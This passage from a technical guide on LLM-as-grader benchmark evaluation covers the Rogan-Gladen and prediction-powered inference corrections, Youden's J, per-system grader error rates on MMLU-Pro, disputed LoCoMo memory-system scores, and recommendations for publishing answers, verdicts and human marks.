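| | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|
| What must be the same in the calibration set and the test | Sensitivity and specificity | The average difference between the grader's marks and people's |
| What may differ | The share of right answers | Nothing that changes that difference |
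| Calibration answers | May come from another system, if the error rates are the same | A random sample from the system under test |
| Effect of a weak grader | The interval grows without limit | With PPI++, the interval approaches that of human marks alone |

Suppose we apply the 6-point difference from the example to a newer system that is right 90% of the time. If the error rates are unchanged, the grader scores the new system at 84%. Subtracting 6 points gives 78%, which is 12 points too low, while Rogan-Gladen gives (0.84 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 90%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation that varied the share of right answers in the calibration set but kept the error rates fixed. Rogan-Gladen's advantage matters only if people want to avoid marking the new system's answers themselves, and it depends on the grader having the same error rates for both systems.

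Lee and colleagues extend their correction to benchmarks with more than two verdicts by replacing the two error rates with a table of how often the grader gives each verdict for each true category. For AA-Omniscience's four verdicts, this would mean estimating 12 rates instead of two, and rare categories such as "partially correct" might have too few examples.

### What Youden's J says about a grader

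J is a good first check because it determines how much any correction can achieve. The table assumes that the system is right 60% of the time and that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal. It also assumes that the grader alone marks 1,000 answers, while both the grader and people mark a random sample of 200. Using only the human marks would give a margin of error of ±6.8 points.

| J | Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ | Human marks needed to match PPI++ without a grader |
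|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | ±4.8 points | ±3.9 points | 605 |
| 0.8 | ±6.5 points | ±4.7 points | 421 |
| 0.6 | ±10.6 points | ±5.7 points | 283 |
| 0.3 | ±24 points | ±6.5 points | 216 |
| 0.1 | more than ±75 points | ±6.8 points | 202 |

The last column shows how many additional human marks would be as useful as the grader's 1,000 verdicts. The number is about 400 when J is 0.9 and 16 when J is 0.3, and people could mark 16 short answers in a few minutes.

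### Why one correction does not suit every system

Measuring the grader's two error rates once is enough to correct the whole ranking only if the grader treats every system's answers the same way. Otherwise, each system needs its own marked sample, which takes more work.

At the LoCoMo audit's rates, two systems that were both right 60% of the time scored 66.3% and 70.5%, because the second gave more vague answers. Suppose people calibrate the grader on the first system, where it accepts 15.8% of wrong answers, and use that rate to correct both scores. The first score becomes 60%, which is correct, but the second becomes 65%, so the second system's false lead grows from 4.2 points to 5.

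This happens with every shared correction. Both scores lose the same amount and both are then divided by the same J, so

corrected lead = raw lead / J

Applying the same Rogan-Gladen correction to two systems can only widen the gap between their raw scores. It never changes their order, so it cannot repair a ranking that the grader got wrong, and the wider gap makes the wrong order look more convincing. Prediction-powered inference has the same limitation when it uses human marks of one system's answers to estimate another system's accuracy. Fiedler shows that this estimate is unbiased only if its weight is 1/J, which makes it the Rogan-Gladen estimate.

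Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give the exact error when people apply a shared correction to a system with its own sensitivity and specificity:

error = [θ × (own sensitivity − shared sensitivity) + (1 − θ) × (shared specificity − own specificity)] / shared J

Two systems swap ranks when the difference between their errors is larger than the true gap between them. The paper is about agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, and it cites an analysis of graders for web agents. In that analysis, three graders recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of the records, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Correcting each agent's score with error rates from the other agents gave results between 18.6 points too low and 9.7 points too high. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun that analysis, and a web agent's records are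 much longer than a benchmark answer. But long answers could cause similar errors when some systems write more than others.

### Fiedler's MMLU-Pro comparison

Fiedler tested shared corrections on real answers. Two systems of similar strength, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered MMLU-Pro questions, and two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, judged the answers. The graders saw each question and the system's reasoning, but not its final option letter or a reference answer, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the true marks, so Fiedler could compare every estimate with the truth.

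One third of the questions formed the calibration set and the rest formed the test set. For the shared correction, Fiedler measured the grader's error rates on Qwen's calibration answers and used them to correct both systems' scores, as a team might do when comparing a new system with one whose answers people have already marked.

On the 717 biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.382 for Qwen's answers and 0.094 for Gemma's. The 95% interval for Gemma's J included zero, so the verdicts on its answers may have carried no information. The difference of 0.289 had an interval from 0.125 to 0.456, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The table shows each method's result for the comparison. Fiedler's estimates are medians over repeated resamples, so the leads can differ slightly from the gap between the two scores.

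| Method | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma's lead, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Raw grader score | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, each system's own error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, same total number of human marks as the shared correction | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

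Gemma was the better system, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from the true difference. The raw scores already had the systems in the wrong order, and the correction multiplied the gap between them by about 2.6, which is 1 divided by Qwen's J of 0.382.

The difference in J between the two systems comes mostly from right answers that the grader rejected. Mistral Large rejected a quarter of Gemma's right answers but only about 1% of Qwen's, which accounts for more than four fifths of the difference. It accepted wrong answers at similar rates, about 65% of Gemma's and 60% of Qwen's. A test using only wrong answers would not have shown the difference in sensitivity, so it is important to compare sensitivity across systems as well as specificity.

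PPI++ was the only method that put Gemma clearly ahead, though it overstated the lead by 10 points. Doubling the number of human marks barely changed the estimate. All the figures come from one random split of the questions, and part of the error could be due to chance if the third used for calibration happened to favor Gemma. With J this low, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human marks, so any quirk in the sample of marked questions affects its estimate.

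On the mathematics questions, the difference in J was less clear. Mistral Large's J was 0.397 for Gemma and 0.516 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. Gemma's true lead over Qwen was 0.3 points, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval of 3.0 to 15.6 points behind. An interval for the difference in J that includes zero is therefore not enough to justify sharing a correction. PPI++ put Gemma 0.9 points behind, with an interval that included the true lead.

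On law questions, Mistral Large's raw scores put both Gemma and Qwen at about 70%, although Gemma answered only 33% of the questions correctly and Qwen 31%. The two errors happened to be nearly equal, so the raw scores gave Gemma a lead of 2.5 points, almost exactly the true lead of 2.6.

These graders had a harder task than answer matching, and their J never exceeded 0.67. The LoCoMo grader that Yu and colleagues checked had a J of about 0.88, so the correction would enlarge a false lead by only 14%. Fiedler's results give good reason to measure error rates for each system, but the size of the errors should not carry over to graders that have a sound reference answer.

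An intermediate solution is to measure error rates for each type of answer instead of each system. Lee and colleagues suggest grouping answers by a feature such as length, correcting each group separately and averaging the results. This works if the grader treats answers within a group alike, whichever system wrote them. However, there can only be a few groups. Ameur and colleagues divided simulated answers into 48 groups and required just five right and five wrong human-marked answers in each. With 600 human marks, the groups that met this requirement contained only 21% of the answers. Marking a random 12% of each system's answers worked much better, with an average error of about 2 points.

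### When only limits on the error rates are known

Sometimes nobody can mark a system's answers, for example because the developers published only its score. People may still be able to estimate limits for the grader's sensitivity and specificity. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) uses such limits to derive a range of possible accuracies.

The Rogan-Gladen formula gives the range directly. The corrected score is lowest when the grader is as lenient as the limits allow, with the highest sensitivity and the lowest specificity, and highest in the opposite case. If the raw score is 66%, sensitivity is between 0.85 and 0.95 and specificity is between 0.6 and 0.8, then:

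- lowest accuracy = (0.66 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.6 − 1) = 47%
- highest accuracy = (0.66 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.8 − 1) = 71%

Sampling error widens this range slightly. The limits must come from human marks on similar systems or from tests that give the grader wrong answers, with results separated by type of error. Verdicts from several graders cannot replace these sources, because a panel also gives only a range unless its graders make independent errors or are calibrated against outside data.

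A range is also the right result when the calibration set lacks a whole type of answer. In one of Ameur and colleagues' examples, a fifth of a system's results were of a type missing from the calibration set. The other four fifths contributed 44.5 points of accuracy, and the missing type could add anywhere from 0 to 20 points, so the total had to be between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true accuracy was 52.5%. Applying the calibrated type's error rates to all the results gave 43.1%, which is below the possible range.

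Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate accuracy more precisely when human marks are scarce by limiting the grader's possible error rates. Their method finds the accuracy, sensitivity and specificity that best explain all the marks, while keeping sensitivity and specificity within set ranges. Each range is calculated from the human marks to contain the true rate with 75% probability. On two datasets, of toxic comments and unsafe responses, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when the researchers also grouped the answers by the grader's confidence. These gains are modest in points of accuracy, since a 30% lower squared error makes the typical error about 16% smaller. If the limits are wrong, adding more data does not correct the estimate. The limits on specificity matter most for a weak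 system, and the limits on sensitivity matter most for a strong one.

Some decisions need only a yes or no, such as whether a system is right more than half the time. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the failure-rate threshold into the rate the grader would report, then subtracts a margin for the uncertainty in both samples. In the running example, the grader would reject 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 40% of the answers from a system that was wrong exactly half the time. The margin at the 5% level is 5.2 points, so the grader must reject fewer than 34.8%. It rejected 34%, which is barely enough to support the claim that the system is right more than half the time.

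### When to correct, give a range or discard the grader

The right choice depends on which human marks exist and what they show. The table below uses a cut-off of 0.3 for J, which is a rule of thumb based on how little a grader with a J that low adds to 200 human marks.

| Situation | What to publish |
|---|---|
| The upper limits on both error rates are below 1% or 2% for every system | The raw score, which can be wrong by no more than the larger error rate, apart from sampling error |
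| Every system has its own random sample of human marks, and J is clearly above 0.3 | The PPI++ estimate and its interval |
| One system has a large calibration set, and small samples from the others show nearly the same error rates | The Rogan-Gladen estimate, with small leads reported as ties |
| A system or a type of answer has no human marks, but people can defend limits on the error rates | A range, and a ranking only where the ranges do not overlap |
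| J is below 0.3 for any system, or its interval includes zero | The human marks alone, until somebody has repaired or replaced the grader |

For the third row, Ameur and colleagues' formula can be used to calculate how large a lead grader error could produce. If a system's sensitivity and specificity could each differ from the shared values by 5 points and J is 0.8, the corrected score could be wrong by 0.05 / 0.8, or about 6 points. Grader error could therefore account for all of a smaller lead over the calibrated system.

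Whoever runs the benchmark should choose the method before seeing the results. With Fiedler's biology answers, someone who chose afterwards could have reported either Gemma 15 points ahead or Qwen 33 points ahead, each with a 95% interval that excluded a tie.

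## Publishing what others need to check the grading

Anyone with the grader's verdicts and a sample of human marks can repeat the corrections in the previous section. Usually only the people who ran the benchmark have this data, and readers see only a score, the name of the grader and perhaps an agreement figure.

### What to publish

| What to publish | What an outsider can then find out |
|---|---|
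| The grader's name, dated version and provider | Did another paper use the same grader? |
| The full grading instruction, with any examples | Would a literal reading pass a vague answer? |
| The grader's settings and the number of runs | How much could the verdicts change on a rerun? |
| The parsing code, and how many answers got no verdict | Did formatting failures change the score? |
| The version of the questions and reference answers, with question numbers | Which questions count, and which have known faults? |
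| Every candidate answer | Would another grader give the same score? |
| Every raw verdict, with the grader's explanation | Which answers did the grader pass, and why? |
| The human-marked sample, the marking rules and how the sample was drawn | Were the people right? |
| Both error rates for each system, with intervals | In which direction is the score likely to be wrong, and by how much? |
| The wrong-answer test, with results for each type of error | Does the grader pass vague answers? |
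| The second grader's verdicts | How much does the score depend on the choice of grader? |
| The raw score next to any corrected score, with the method | What did the correction change? |

The candidate answers are the most important thing to publish, because outsiders can use them to run a new grader, mark a sample by hand and calculate new error rates. Otherwise, outsiders have to run the tested system again, and it may no longer exist in the same form. A LoCoMo run produces only 1,540 scored answers, which fit in one spreadsheet.

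Some benchmark makers keep their questions secret so that developers can't train on them. They can still publish complete records for a small random sample and give an outside checker the rest.

### Disputed scores on LoCoMo

Several published LoCoMo scores have been hard to reproduce. Most of the known causes have little to do with the grader, but people found them only through public arguments because the answers and verdicts were not available together.

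The largest gap is for EverMemOS, a memory system from the company EverMind. EverMind's press release *EverMemOS Redefines Efficiency in AI Memory* (2025) gives a figure of 92.32%. Third parties reported 38.38%, and penfieldlabs cites a thread on the EverMemOS code repository as one of several failed reproductions. Lenient grading is unlikely to explain this gap by itself. If both runs had produced the same answers, and 38.38% of them were right, the grader behind the higher score must have accepted about 88% of the wrong ones. Even the LoCoMo audit's vague answers passed only 63% of the time. More likely, the runs produced different answers or one of them had a technical fault, such as a parser that missed verdicts. Comparing the saved answers from both runs would show which.

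Users have also failed to reproduce Mem0's scores. *ATANT v1.1* (Tanguturi, 2026), a paper from a company with its own memory benchmark, lists their reports. In May 2025, one user could not match the published scores by running Mem0's code locally (issue 2800). In January 2026, another could not match them on Mem0's hosted platform (issue 3944).

According to Mem0's documentation, its current scores come from the hosted platform, which has optimizations that the open-source version lacks, so open-source users should not expect identical scores. This could explain a failure to reproduce the scores on a local machine, but not on the platform itself.

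According to Hebb Mind, the user in issue 3944 scored about 0.20 because the platform stamped memories with the current date instead of the dates in the conversations. That is a fault in the memory system's input, not in the grading, but it may not fully explain the score. Only 321 of the 1,540 scored questions are about time, so getting all of them wrong would lower the score by at most 21 percentage points. Either the wrong dates also led to wrong answers on other questions, or something else went wrong.

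Bao and colleagues came much closer. Their own run of Mem0 scored 67.36%, against 66.88% in the results they list for comparison. But the scores for each question category look very different. On "open-domain" questions, Mem0 scored 53.47% in their run and 72.93% in the comparison results.

The category names seem to be the cause. With the category sizes implied by Bao and colleagues' own run, the listed scores average 62.14%, not 66.88%. They average exactly 66.88% if the names are reassigned as in this table.

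| Questions in the category | Listed score for Mem0 | Bao and colleagues' run |
|---|---|---|
| 841 | 72.93% ("open-domain") | 77.05% ("single-hop") |
| 321 | 55.51% ("temporal") | 49.74% ("temporal") |
| 282 | 67.13% ("single-hop") | 63.24% ("multi-hop") |
| 96 | 51.15% ("multi-hop") | 53.47% ("open-domain") |

Matched this way, no category differs by more than 6 points. Question numbers next to the verdicts would have made the mix-up obvious.

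Zep, another company that sells a memory system, has at least five LoCoMo scores:

| Score | Who published it | What is known about the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 65.99% | Mem0, in its 2025 paper | Zep says Mem0 set up its system wrongly |
| 84% | Zep, at first | Zep later said it had miscalculated |
| 58.44% | A thread on Zep's repository | A recalculation of the 84% |
| 75.14% | Zep, after its correction | Zep's own set-up |
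| 94.7% | Zep, as listed by Mem0 in 2026 | A later claim |

Zep says in *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* that Mem0 gave both speakers the user role and added dates to the message text instead of using the proper field. Hebb Mind reports that Mem0 responded by accusing Zep of a configuration error.

Zep's 84% was a counting problem. Tanguturi quotes Mem0's co-founder arguing in the thread that both the correct answers and the total must come from LoCoMo's first four categories. On those 1,540 questions, 84% is about 1,294 correct answers, and the recalculated 58.44% is 900. The difference of 394 is less than the 446 questions in the fifth category, so Zep may have counted correct answers from that category without adding its questions to the total. This does not explain why Zep's corrected score is still almost 17 points above the recalculated one. A published file of answers and verdicts would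 let anyone recount the correct answers.

Copied scores can also look like independent checks. A leaderboard by Mem0 (2026) compares Zep's 94.7% with a third-party result of 75.1% from ByteRover, another vendor. The 75.1% matches Zep's own corrected score to one decimal place, so ByteRover may have repeated that score instead of running a test.

Almost all questions in the fifth category have an empty reference answer, which has caused scoring errors in both directions. AutoMem's program matched any answer to the empty text and gave the company's system 100%. Tanguturi found that a script distributed with Mem0's code did the opposite, marking every answer to these questions wrong, including correct refusals. Anyone who read a few dozen verdicts from either program would have noticed the error.

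Changing one thing at a time helps separate the effect of grading from other causes. When Hebb Mind regraded its answers with Mem0's instruction, its score rose by 4.1 points but stayed 13.7 points below the 91.6% that Mem0 advertised. Hebb Mind attributes the remaining gap to Mem0's more elaborate prompt for writing answers, but it did not test this. The two companies also used different grading models, so part of the gap could come from grading. If Mem0's answers were public, Hebb Mind could settle this by grading them too.

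### How recent papers keep records

*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models know the features of English and Kiswahili that early reading lessons rely on. Its program grades multiple-choice answers with text patterns. If no pattern finds an option letter, Claude Sonnet 5 grades the answer as a fallback. Three graders from different developers vote on the short answers, and each writes a reason for its verdict. For every answer, the program records whether the verdict came from a pattern, the three graders or the fallback grader, or that there was no verdict.

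With these labels, readers can see how much the unreadable answers affect the scores. The table is based on the paper's counts, except for the scores that treat unreadable answers as wrong. The benchmark never scores them that way.

| System and language | Unreadable answers | Score if they count as wrong | Score without them | Score after the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, English | 34 of 137 | 69.3% | 92.2% | 94.2% |
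| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kiswahili | 34 of 135 | 58.5% | 78.2% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, English | 40 of 137 | 38.0% | 53.6% | 48.9% |

Leaving out unreadable answers raised Qwen's score and slightly lowered Claude's, while counting them as wrong would have lowered Claude's English score by 25 points. If a paper reports only the final percentage, readers can't tell how it treated these answers.

The fallback grader accepted all 34 of the unreadable English answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model from the grader's own developer. It may well have been right, since it only had to recognise an option letter. Lelièvre and colleagues checked their graders for favouritism by comparing each with the other two, but this check is impossible when only one grader reads an answer. Someone could find these 34 answers by their label and read them in a few minutes.

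The written reasons helped during development, when many models kept giving a synonym that the graders rejected and the researchers realised it was missing from the list of accepted answers. Their published checks are less likely to reveal such omissions because they compare the graders only with one another. All three graders agreed on 97.0% of the Kiswahili short answers and 92.1% of the English ones, but they share an instruction that forbids synonyms, so they would probably all reject a correct answer missing from the list.

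Other records have acknowledged gaps. AutoMem lists its default grader as "gpt-4o" and warns that this is a rolling alias, a name the provider can switch to a newer model at any time. Someone who reruns the test a year later with the same setting may be using a different grader.

In *CoMem*, a paper on reusing a model's earlier computation, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared their method with another on the LoCoMo benchmark, using a text-matching rule to grade answers. Their method scored 23.36% and the other 16.77% to 17.37%, but they acknowledge that their saved files do not prove that both methods received identical examples. Saving a question number with each answer would have avoided this doubt, whether a rule or a model graded the answers.

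### What official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until the end of March and describes the practices as voluntary. Two of them would cover a grader's verdicts, although neither is specific to model graders. The draft advises evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", as quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). It also suggests releasing transcripts, which Princeton's comment supports.

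More specific advice followed in July from a group of nine countries and the European Union. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the NIST draft and is written for outside testers. It has several recommendations on model graders:

- Testers should keep the grader's logs as well as those of the tested model, and record the model version, provider, code version, prompts and scoring settings.
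- They should use the same graders and criteria for every model they compare.
- They should check the grader for bias, and its verdicts should be "validated against human judgements on a representative sample".
- They may use several graders, measure how often these agree, and apply prediction-powered inference.

The guidance covers much of the list above, but it tells testers to keep the grader's logs, not to publish them. It also doesn't mention separate rates for false acceptances and false rejections, or a test with deliberately wrong answers. A team could follow all of it and still publish only a score and an agreement figure, which may not show that the grader is lenient.

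The minimum public disclosure that penfieldlabs proposes includes the grader, its prompt, the number of runs, the standard deviation, and details of how the memory system stores text and writes answers. It leaves out the answers, the verdicts and any human marks, so a reader could repeat the experiment but not check the original grading.

### When the grader changes

Providers update and withdraw models, so a benchmark that lasts for years will need more than one grader. Fiedler notes that practitioners' guides already recommend rerunning an evaluation on the same human-marked answers when the grader changes. To connect the old scores with the new ones, benchmark maintainers can:

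1. Save all candidate answers and verdicts before the old grader disappears.
2. Choose an overlap set of saved answers from weak and strong systems, including the human-marked sample.
3. Grade the set with the new grader, keeping the instruction and references unchanged.
4. Publish the change for each system, with an interval, and both graders' error rates.

Suppose the old grader accepted 325 of one system's 500 answers and the new one accepts 300, so the score falls from 65% to 60%. Both graders accept 290 of the same answers, which means 35 answers change from accepted to rejected and 10 change the other way. Because both graders marked the same answers, the 95% interval for the change in score is only ±2.6 points. Grading two separate sets of 500 answers would give about ±6 points.

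Subtracting these 5 points from every old score would be wrong, because a change in leniency affects weak systems more than strong ones.

Regrading all the answers is better and often cheap. Feng and colleagues paid $0.0008 per answer for a yes/no grader. At that price, regrading 12 systems on LoCoMo's 1,540 scored questions would cost about $15. The maintainers can then publish the scores as a new version of the leaderboard and keep the old version next to it.

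If the old grader is no longer available but the answers and its verdicts were saved, maintainers can still compare it with the new grader. If only the answers were saved, they can regrade them but can't tell how much of any change comes from the new grader rather than ordinary variation between runs. Old scores with no saved answers belong in a separate table.

### Reading a results table

Suppose a paper reports these results for four invented systems on a benchmark of 1,000 questions. The paper identifies Grader X by the model's name and version date, and prints the instruction it was given. People marked random samples of the answers from two of the systems, Birch and Alder.

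| System | Score | Grader | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Answers published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 71.0% (667 of 940) | "GPT-4o" | Not reported | Not reported | No |
| Birch | 66.0% | Grader X | 33 of 130 | 7 of 170 | Yes |
| Alder | 63.0% | Grader X | 6 of 110 | 8 of 190 | Yes |
| Dogwood | 31.0% | Grader X | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |

Checking the totals shows that Cedar's score leaves out 60 answers, perhaps because the grader gave no verdict on them. If all 60 were wrong, Cedar's score would be 66.7%, barely ahead of Birch's.

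**Comparing scores requires checking that the grader and instruction are the same.** Cedar had a different grader, identified only by an alias. Cedar's true accuracy is about 57% if all 60 missing answers are wrong and its grader accepts the same share of wrong answers as Grader X did for Birch and rejects no right ones. It is almost 73% if all 60 missing answers are right and the grader makes no errors. That range is too wide to rank Cedar against Birch or Alder, so first place in the table is weak evidence of higher accuracy.

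Grader X accepts 25% of Birch's wrong answers but only 5% of Alder's, so the two systems' raw scores are not comparable. Birch may give vaguer answers, which a reader can check by looking at the 33 wrong answers that passed.

Using the grader's error rates for each system separately, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives corrected scores of 63.7% for Alder (±4.2 points) and 57.6% for Birch (±6.6 points). Alder leads by about 6 points, but the margin of error on the difference is almost 8 points, so the data don't support Birch's published lead or establish that Alder is better.

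Dogwood's score is so low that it is almost certainly the weakest of the three systems that Grader X marked, even though no human marked its answers. For Dogwood to match Birch's corrected score, Grader X would have to have rejected at least 46% of Dogwood's right answers, and it rejects only about 4% of right answers from the other two systems.

The same reasoning applies to other missing items:

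| What is missing | What a reader may still conclude |
|---|---|
| The dated version of the grader | Systems graded together may be comparable, but not with scores from other papers |
| The grading instruction | How often the grader accepted answers, but not what it counted as correct |
| Human marks, when the answers are public | Only leads too large for plausible grader error to explain |
| The answers, when error rates are reported | The corrected score, if the reader trusts the authors' marking |
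| Everything except the score | That some grader accepted this share of the answers |

Dogwood's answers are public, so a reader who needs a firmer conclusion about it can supply the missing marks. *Judging the Judges* reports ten seconds per short answer, and at that rate marking 300 would take 50 minutes.
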